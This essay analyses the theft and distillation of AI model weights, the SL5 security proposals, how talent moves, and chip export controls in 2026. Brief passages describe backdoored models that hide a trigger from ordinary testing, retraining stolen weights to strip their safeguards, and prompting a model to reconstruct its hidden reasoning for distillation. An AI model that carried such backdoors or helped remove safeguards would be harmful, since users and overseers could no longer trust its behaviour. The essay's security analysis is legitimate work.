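Even with GE's files on a brush seal, Xiaoqing Zheng and his business partner could not make a good one, according to prosecutors. By contrast, a thief who copies an AI model's weights has nothing to manufacture, and on suitable chips the copy immediately gives answers of the same quality as the original. The owner still has the original and so may not notice the theft.

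### A worked example

The leading American developers do not publish the size of their models, but the Chinese firm Moonshot AI does. The download page for its July 2026 model, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the computing company Yotta Labs (2026). That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot must store most of them in compressed form. At 16 bits each, a common format in training, the file would be 5.6 terabytes.

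The smaller file contains about 12.5 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of a connection gives the time needed to copy it:

| Connection speed | Time to copy 1.56 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 21 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 3.5 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 35 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 144 days |

The file also fits on one portable drive. The chip maker AMD (2026) ran a working copy of Kimi K3 on eight of its processors, which together have about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to serve the model to users.

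Serving many people takes far more. Suppose each chip produces 500 tokens a second. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, but the ratios between the rows would stay the same.

| Use of the stolen model | Tokens per day | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI agents working day and night at 50 tokens a second | 4.3 billion | 100 |
| 1 million people using 10,000 tokens a day each | 10 billion | 230 |
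| 1 million programmers using 1 million tokens a day each | 1 trillion | 23,000 |

An intelligence service could therefore use a stolen model with a few hundred chips. The smuggling network that American prosecutors exposed in December 2025 had handled several thousand chips. A country would need tens of thousands to run its whole software industry on the model, so a chip shortage limits mass use much more than it limits spying or hacking.

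### What the thief does not get

A thief who takes only the weights does not get the developer's training data, its know-how or the software around the model, such as the tools that let the model search files, run programs and check its own work. Competent engineers can rebuild much of that software and can often work out the model's structure from the names and dimensions of the blocks of numbers in the file, but training a successor is much harder.

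*To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argues that if China stopped publishing new open-weight models, Western companies' products built on the existing ones would keep working but fall behind. The same is true of a stolen model, which would keep working but fall behind newer ones unless the thief could steal or develop a replacement.

Sequoia also warns that having a model's weights does not prove the model is safe to use. Someone could have trained it to behave normally until it meets a trigger that ordinary testing might never find. A thief has even more reason to worry, because a developer that expected a theft could leave such a model where spies would find it, much as Gus Weiss proposed feeding faulty technology to the KGB.

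Still, a thief can do more with stolen weights than run the model. It can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, or use it to train other models through distillation, with full access to its reasoning and no risk of having accounts banned. A model that is good at AI research could also help the thief build the next one. If AI comes to do most of that research, the weights would provide part of the ability to develop new models, the kind of ability that engine drawings always left out.

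### How long does a stolen model stay valuable?

A stolen model falls behind as developers release better ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024 on a score that combines many tests. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. At that pace, if today's best model were stolen, it could complete tasks about a third as long as those of the best model available seven months from now, and about a sixth as long as those of the best model a year from now. Two models from spring 2026 exceeded the trend, so stolen models may now fall behind faster.

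But the thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one it already has. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier can differ widely. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that Chinese model about eight months behind in the spring of 2026, but DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, chose its tests in advance and included some unpublished ones, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a well-known set of hard science questions, close to the 96 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was larger on CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, where the two models scored 44 and 78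 percent. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead on CAISI's overall scale. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times higher.

Reporting the gap as a percentage can make it look trivial. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Estimates in months also depend on the method. Developers release models at intervals, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so an analyst has to match a Chinese model with a slightly better American one, match it with a slightly worse one, or fit a line through them all. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by four months and 8 points on average since January 2026. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months rather than four.

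The gap also changes quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, and it overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) put it three points behind the best closed model in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), probably because American developers had since released stronger models.

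China may trail most in hacking ability. American and British government testers measured how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could turn known software flaws into working attacks, a test described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

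So a stolen copy of the best American model on the market would probably put China four to eight months ahead of its own best model, and perhaps further ahead in hacking. By comparison, the Nene engine saved the Soviet Union two to three years. But a thief who took a model before its release would also gain the time left until release, and one with lasting access to the developer's systems could take each new model as it appeared.

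### What protection would take

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, is the usual starting point. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. It also identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
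|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state services |
| SL5 | Those services' highest-priority operations |

A rival state that badly wanted a model would be an SL5 attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes such an operation as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the leading AI developers.

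The task force would keep the systems for developing and running the strongest models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights would sit in smaller enclaves that run only approved software, each in a single building. Staff would enter the secure areas in pairs, after vetting that includes interviews with people who know them. Shielded rooms would stop the equipment's radio emissions from leaking information.

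The task force also wants hardware that physically limits how much data can leave an enclave, which would slow a theft because the weights are so large. At 1 megabit per second, Kimi K3's file would take 144 days to get out, even if nobody noticed the theft.

The limit works less well for a model with many customers, because the answers it sends them have to leave too. If a token takes up about 32 bits, the 1,000 agents in the earlier example produce as much data as the weight file every 90 days. A million ordinary users produce as much in 39 days, and a million programmers in about nine hours. A thief who could hide in 1 percent of the programmers' traffic would need about 39 days to steal the file. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output. The limit therefore suits a model that a developer keeps for its own research better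 than one it sells to the public.

These measures would slow developers down. Companies now spread some training across distant data centres, but the draft standard would require any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the limit to travel on encrypted drives, and the task force concedes that this may make such training impractical. Current chips are also not ready for these measures. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to protect their memory, and commercial security designs are generally not meant to stop an attacker who can physically tamper with the chip. Chip makers need years to develop new protections.

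### What developers do now

No developer has shown publicly that it meets SL5. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the task force's leader said that the companies do not publish their levels and that some weights had still been stored on researchers' own computers and laptops. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

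The protections Anthropic introduced for its strongest models in May 2025 targeted criminal groups and other non-state thieves, and did not cover a state operation aimed specifically at the company. It has since tightened them. From April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security work and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Cutting outbound traffic is a step towards the task force's idea, but it is much less strict than a physical limit.

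On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to "improve the security guarding its model weights" and to improve alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on stronger models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

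The delay is good evidence that Anthropic did not consider its security adequate for the next model. In six weeks a company can tighten access rules and monitoring, but it can't put up shielded buildings or obtain a new kind of chip.

Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that state hackers could easily steal the leading developers' secrets. Harjas cites a July 2026 break-in at OpenAI, in which the security start-up Hacktron took over two employee accounts. Employee accounts are easier to reach than weights, which a company can keep on separate systems. But a state has far more resources than a small start-up, so the break-in does count against OpenAI's ability to withstand a state's attack.

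Companies may be unable to reach SL5 alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that only governments can provide secure sites and counterintelligence against foreign spies, and that the market does not reward companies enough for protecting national security. Private employers also cannot vet staff as thoroughly as a government can. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) proposed that the United States run a national programme to reach SL5. These authors are security specialists who would expect more spending on security, but the developers' own conduct also suggests that companies may be unable to reach SL5 alone.

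Timing may be the biggest problem. Thiergart and colleagues worry most about a developer whose AI does nearly all of its AI research. They quote OpenAI as expecting automated researchers by 2028, and Amodei as saying AI might build its own successor within one or two years. If those forecasts are right, the most valuable weights could exist before the buildings meant to protect them do.

### Protecting a model's answers

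SL5 would do little against distillation, so developers have to rely on other defences. They can check who their customers are, limit how much each one uses, and hide part of what the model produces.

Identity checks make distillation slower and more expensive, because a rival has to find real people or companies willing to sign up on its behalf, or buy access through resellers. But honest customers have to hand over documents too, and some will choose a supplier that asks for less. Sequoia expects such checks to hinder companies but not to stop a state-backed campaign.

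Usage limits are easy to get around by spreading the work across many accounts. Anthropic's June 2026 figures for Alibaba average about 1,160 exchanges per account. Even if the campaign had lasted only six weeks, that would be fewer than 28 a day, which a programmer using Claude for ordinary work could easily exceed. A limit low enough to stop the campaign would have driven away many paying customers. Anthropic has had to look for patterns across accounts instead, such as shared payment methods or similar questions.

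Modern models work through a problem at length before they answer, and hiding this reasoning makes them harder to copy, because a student model learns more from the full working than from the answer alone. OpenAI has shown users only a summary of the reasoning since it released o1 in 2024. Rivals look for ways around such limits. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind answers it had already given. Such a reconstruction may differ from the original reasoning, but it can still be useful for training. Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers, who pay for reasoning they cannot read and find it harder to see where an answer went wrong.

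Some evidence suggests that the defences worked in autumn 2026. 佘 reports that Chinese developers released no flagship models between late July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, only smaller and cheaper ones, and that many observers took this as a sign that the developers had depended on distillation. 佘 considers K3.1 Pro a counterexample because Moonshot improved its model despite the new defences. Moonshot had earlier credited K3's progress to its own design work.

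K3.1 Pro is weaker evidence than it looks. Franzen describes it as K3 with further training, so a new underlying design cannot explain most of the improvement. Distillation also helps most during further training, and Moonshot could have reused answers it collected before the defences tightened, though it could equally have improved K3 by its own methods. Two quiet months are also too short to prove much. However, 钛媒体's *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a December 2026 article on a Chinese technology site, likewise lists the reduced scope for distillation and China's shortage of computing power among the reasons American models have pulled ahead again.

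The rules also restrict American companies that obey them. Sequoia cites Thinking Machines, an American developer that trained its Inkling model partly on material from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 because it could do so legally, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid such use of their models. Sequoia proposes that the leading developers sell verified Western companies a licence to train on their outputs, with a delay and audits. Sequoia invests in start-ups and would benefit from this. The proposal would not stop foreign distillation, but it would reduce the burden of the defences on American companies.

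### Do open-weight models make weight security pointless?

A rival doesn't need to steal an open-weight model, and the best ones are only months behind the closed models that developers guard. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. On this view, SL5 would impose great expense and delay on American developers to protect a lead that will soon disappear anyway.

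Guarding an older closed model achieves very little if a free model is just as good. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models in mid-2026 matched closed models from four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models from 2025. Developers lose control of weights once they are public, as Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) also stresses.

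It is much weaker for the newest models. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. A theft would remove that time. A few months also matter more when a new model is a big advance. Amodei argued in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had proved such models strategically important. He runs the company that made it, but AISI also measured an unusually large jump in the model's hacking ability.

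Leaks may be part of why the gap is small. If distillation helps open models keep up, protecting outputs better would widen the gap and make stolen weights more valuable. The supply of open models could also shrink. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. That would hurt countries that rely on downloading them, but China would still have its own models.

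Developers could therefore reserve the strictest protection for a few models at a time and relax it once a rival has something as good. To judge when that has happened, a developer should compare its model with the rival's best one, not with its own next release. The Air Ministry made this mistake in 1946, when it compared the Nene with Rolls-Royce's next engines instead of Soviet ones.

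## Can training know-how, staff and chips be kept from a rival state?

A stolen model goes out of date within months, so a thief who wants to keep up also needs the know-how, staff and chips to train a successor. Jet engine makers have had to guard something similar to each of these.

### Ideas short enough to remember

In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a rule for spending a fixed budget of computing. A developer can use the budget for a bigger model or for more training text, and the work needed is roughly:

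arithmetic operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

After training more than 400 models, DeepMind researchers concluded that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens for each parameter. To check the rule, they trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed an earlier DeepMind model four times its size that had taken about as much computing to train.

DeepMind chose to publish the rule, but one employee could have memorized it and taken it to a rival. Whittle's proposal to skew his engine's turbine blades was just as short, yet Rover took almost two years to see that it mattered. An AI developer would learn whether such an idea mattered much sooner, since it can often test one on a small model in days.

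Companies also give ideas away by launching products. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model, o1, without explaining in detail how it had trained it. DeepSeek showed a similar model in November, and in January 2025 it released R1 with a paper that set out its method. The model writes a group of attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program marks each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in the attempts with high scores:

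score = (attempt's mark − group's average mark) ÷ standard deviation of the group's marks

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and get a mark of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives right attempts a score of about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. The model can be trained on these scores without being shown examples of good reasoning.

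DeepSeek had published this formula in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so OpenAI's launch mainly revealed that teaching a model to reason was worth a large budget. DeepSeek may also have had other help. American agencies date its distillation campaigns to late 2024, though the company has denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs. The method spread even faster after DeepSeek released its R1 paper. Within about a week, a group at Berkeley had reproduced the effect in a very small model for roughly $30.

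### Experience that is harder to write down

Large training runs also depend on hands-on experience, as factory work does. In July 2024 Meta described 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Engineers need software that finds the failing part and restarts the run from a saved copy. They also have to judge whether a sudden rise in the model's errors will pass or ruin weeks of work. A team that has only used a thousand chips has seen few of these problems, much as Chinese designers whose engines lasted 30 hours could not learn what fails after 300.

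This experience is partly tied to particular hardware. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and had returned to Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek knew how to train a strong model, so either it lacked experience with the Ascend chips or they were not good enough.

Still, AI engineers lose this kind of advantage more easily than a foundry does. They write much of what they learn into software, which a departing employee or a hacker can copy. Some of it is also public, since Meta published its list of faults. A rival can also ask an AI model for help, as Alibaba did when it used Claude to build its training infrastructure. As AI models do more of this work, more of the know-how will be stored in weights and files instead of in people's heads.

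New ideas probably reach a well-staffed rival within months. Skill at running very large clusters takes longer to acquire, and a country short of chips gets less practice, but nobody has measured the delay well.

### The cryptography findings

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began trying to keep an important mathematical result secret while admitting that it exists. According to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while they were testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them, and users have to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods based on different mathematics.

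The companies told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly stay silent about their unpublished cryptography research, because people needed a reason to change their systems. A week of conflicting warnings had also rattled markets, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. The companies' statement appeared to rule out an imminent collapse of encryption, as Johnson (2026) observed in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. But it also helps rivals, who now know that the weaknesses exist and that AI can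 find them. Rivals can also leave the American government's post-quantum standards out of their search, because the statement says the findings do not affect those standards.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, had objected a day earlier. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes careful disclosure and closer work between the companies and security agencies, but opposes slowing the research itself because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a few laboratories. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. The two companies cited her argument to defend their testing.

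Her reasoning also implies that secrecy about results can only delay rivals. Two earlier cases from cryptography suggest how long the delay might be. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way of encrypting messages. Three researchers at MIT found the same method independently and published it in 1977. In 1974 IBM discovered a powerful method of attacking ciphers and kept it quiet at the request of the National Security Agency. Academics published the same method around 1990. Those secrets lasted about 4 and 16 years, at a time when few people outside governments were working on such problems.

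The new secret will probably not last as long, since two companies found the weaknesses separately within a few months. If a rival needs a model as strong as theirs, the usual gap between Chinese and American models suggests a delay of 4 to 14 months, or somewhat longer because the models that found the weaknesses are unreleased.

That may be enough for the companies themselves. They had planned to move their systems to the new cryptography over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Many banks, hospitals and governments will take longer. Changing systems also does not protect old messages, because a state that has stored intercepted traffic can decrypt it once it finds the method.

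A short delay is useful here because defenders can use the time. A developer that keeps a training method secret for six months gets a six-month lead but cannot make the method harmless before it leaks.

### Where Chinese AI researchers trained

Chinese AI companies recruit mostly from people who trained in China. In 2025 the Hoover Institution at Stanford University examined about 200 researchers who had worked on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. Bloomberg similarly found, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, that many of China's elite AI specialists developed their skills after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, mostly at Chinese technology giants or start-ups.

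Over the same period, China had been keeping more of its graduates. The American think tank MacroPolo traced the authors of papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference:

| Authors at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from a Chinese university | 29% | 47% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

These figures suggest that China's position in AI is closer to that of General Electric in 1941, which needed only drawings and some advice, than to that of the French engine makers in 1945, which needed Oestrich's whole team. A rule that kept every Chinese citizen out of American AI companies would cut Chinese companies off from one source of new ideas, but they would still have most of their staff.

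The United States would lose more. In MacroPolo's 2022 data, researchers with Chinese first degrees made up 38 percent of these authors at American institutions, slightly more than the share with American first degrees. Most of them stay. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there.

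### Travel limits, visas and hiring rules

China's government also worries about losing staff. Since early 2026, leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed approval to travel abroad, InternetUA reports. A regulation that took effect on 15 September lets the authorities stop anyone who might endanger industrial or technological security from leaving the country, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month, officials began telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*).

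Chinese officials had become more anxious after Meta bought the Chinese-founded AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later ordered the companies to undo. The travel limits make it harder for American companies to recruit established Chinese researchers, but they may also persuade ambitious young people to leave before they become important enough to need permission. Researchers who cannot travel also miss the conferences and private conversations through which ideas spread. The Soviet Union suffered a similar loss when it isolated its German engineers.

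The United States has mostly limited who may enter. Since 2020 it has refused visas to many graduate students and researchers from Chinese universities that it links to the Chinese army. This may block some people sent to collect technology, but also others who would have stayed and worked for American companies. The worst outcome is to train someone and then drive them out. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of communist sympathies and took away his security clearance. They kept him in the country for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

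Hiring rules might do better, because knowledge of training methods ages quickly. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing British staff to wait up to a year before joining a competitor. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so most of what a researcher knew would be out of date after a year. But California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Long waiting periods would also put off recruits and slow the movement of staff between American companies that has helped the whole industry.

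Confidentiality agreements are much weaker once someone has moved abroad. In 2019 the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML won an $845 million judgment over stolen trade secrets. The defendant filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with government support, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

### Why chips resemble the hot section

An AI developer can rent a data centre and hire engineers, but it cannot easily make its own chips. A rival can strip a finished chip layer by layer and photograph its circuits, much as Soviet engineers measured the parts of the Nene engine, but the photographs do not show how the factory made it. Making a chip takes more than a thousand steps over about three months, and a mistake in an early step may go unnoticed until the end.

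The most demanding step is lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and the best of these put a layer of water above the wafer to sharpen the image, a method called immersion. The newest use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which draws much finer patterns. To make that light, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to about 200,000°C. The mirrors that focus it take months to produce. Only ASML sells EUV machines, for around $250 million each.

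Like a blade foundry, a chip factory has to learn how to avoid tiny flaws. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is about:

share without defects = e^(−*A* × *D*)

Here *A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the number of serious defects per unit of area. Nvidia's H200 covers about 8.1 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 44 percent of such chips would have no serious defects, but at 0.5, fewer than 2 percent would. Manufacturers salvage many flawed chips by switching off the faulty sections, but a factory with poor control still wastes most of its output. It improves by processing many wafers and tracing each fault to its cause. The Xian factory lacked this kind of production experience when it tried to build the Spey.

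Suppliers matter as much for chipmaking machines as they do for turbine blades. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and an EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). The German company Zeiss makes EUV optics in a subsidiary that works only for ASML.

### Former ASML staff in Shenzhen

In early 2025 a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed China's first prototype EUV machine. Reuters reports that former ASML engineers built it by reverse engineering ASML's machines, and that people close to the project thought this would have been nearly impossible without those engineers. The team included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers, who know a lot and face fewer professional constraints. China had been offering semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000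 to $700,000). One recruit received an identity card in a false name with his bonus, and then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases.

About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from older machines while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus for every successful reassembly. The project also salvages parts from old ASML machines and buys others through intermediaries. Like Plant No. 2 at Kuibyshev, it has experienced foreign-trained engineers and new graduates working together in a closed compound with equipment from the original maker, but its recruits came willingly and for good pay.

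The prototype generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip when Reuters described it in December 2025. It is many times larger than ASML's machines, which are about the size of a school bus, and its main weakness was the optics. China was again promoting its EUV progress in October 2026, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, still saw a large gap.

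ASML had an EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with its machines didn't reach the market until 2019. Low and colleagues estimate from this history that China will need another 12 to 14 years after its 2025 prototype, or until 2037 to 2039. That is in line with China's WS-10 engine, which took about 15 years to get from its first appearance in fighters to reliable use across new aircraft.

Other forecasts sound very different, partly because they count different achievements:

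| Who | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Large-scale use for advanced chips in the mid-2030s | Large-scale use in the late 2030s |
| UBS, a bank | High-volume use in two to five years | No viable machine within a decade |
| Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, March 2026 | Entirely Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project, late 2025 | Not given | First working chips by about 2030 (official target 2028) |

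The UBS forecast, reported in The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, does not necessarily conflict with the later date for DUV, because Low and colleagues count only machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, which Taiwan's TSMC began producing in 2018.

China could beat the forecast. It can skip ASML's dead ends, such as the xenon ASML tried before settling on tin. The government also has a $48 billion fund for the chip industry and wants more than one supplier to succeed. Low and colleagues treat help from AI as a large uncertainty, and AI could write control software or simulate designs long before it can polish mirrors. But Chinese suppliers of optics and light-sensitive chemicals have far less experience than ASML's suppliers.

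### What China can make now

China's most advanced chips are at 7 nanometres, while TSMC is producing at 2. Chinese factories make the 7-nanometre chips on imported deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by drawing each fine pattern in several passes, which takes more time and allows more errors. About 180 of these machines arrived between 2021 and 2024. According to Low and colleagues, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, reached 7 nanometres largely because Liang Mong Song moved there from TSMC and Samsung with a group of engineers.

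Even some Chinese chips have relied on foreign factories. In October 2025 the Canadian firm TechInsights reported finding parts from TSMC and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's Ascend 910C, one of China's leading AI chips. The first MiG-15 prototype likewise depended on an imported engine.

Chinese companies now sell large numbers of machines for etching wafers and depositing thin layers on them, but they have lagged badly in lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at about five DUV machines a year, against 130 from ASML. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that domestic immersion machines entered limited production in the summer of 2026. But the flagship model from Yuliangsheng, a company in Huawei's network, uses lenses that Zeiss sells only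 to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The H200 decision and its reversal

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, a slightly newer model than the banned H100, to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, then moved such sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

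The rule measured a chip by its total processing performance, roughly its trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800. The limit was 21,000, so Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, at 36,000 or more, did not qualify. Exporters had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers needed. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

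Every shipment also had to pass through an American testing laboratory. That let the government charge a 25 percent tariff as the chips entered the country, as the law journal article *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026) explains. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

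Other parts of the policy became stricter during the year. In May the bureau confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed licences, according to the law firm briefing *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). In November it issued a rule on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as closing a way around the limits on physical shipments.

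Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the rule, which has been in force since 19 November. It requires a licence for chips in any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. It also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. The rule formally withdrew an unenforced Biden-era classification that would have controlled exports of some model weights.

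The threshold equals about 760 H200s, which is too few for a frontier training run but enough for many other uses. DeepSeek's final run for its V3 model took about two months on 2,048 chips of similar raw speed, so 760 H200s could repeat it in about five months.

On 17 November Nvidia said it would stop selling H200 chips in China, even though it had US approval. Colette Kress, the acting chief executive, made the announcement days after Jensen Huang stepped down, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, blamed national security pressures that were changing its market.

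### Do sales pay for the lead or give it away?

Huang had argued for years that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". One argument for selling is that the income pays for the next generation of chips. Rolls-Royce expected the same of its engine sales in 1946, when it promised to keep "several steps ahead". In the financial year ending in January 2025, Nvidia took in about $17 billion in China, more than the $13 billion it spent on research.

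But Nvidia's total sales that year were about $130 billion, so it could have paid for the research several times over without China. It was also selling nearly every advanced chip its suppliers could make, so a chip sold to China often meant one fewer for an American customer. That is why the January rule made exporters certify that their sales to China would not leave American customers short. Rolls-Royce had just lost its wartime orders and needed customers much more than Nvidia did.

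The main danger in selling chips is that the buyer will use them immediately, rather than that it will copy them. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, the 50 percent limit would have allowed it to sell 500,000 to China, more than 240 times the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3's final training run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

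### Do controls delay a rival or push it to build its own?

People who work close to China's chip industry told Reuters that the controls have slowed it for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. The controls have had less effect on AI models. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, even though the main controls date from 2022. The gap might have been smaller without them, and smuggling, stockpiles and rented chips have weakened them, so a tighter ban could do more than this record suggests.

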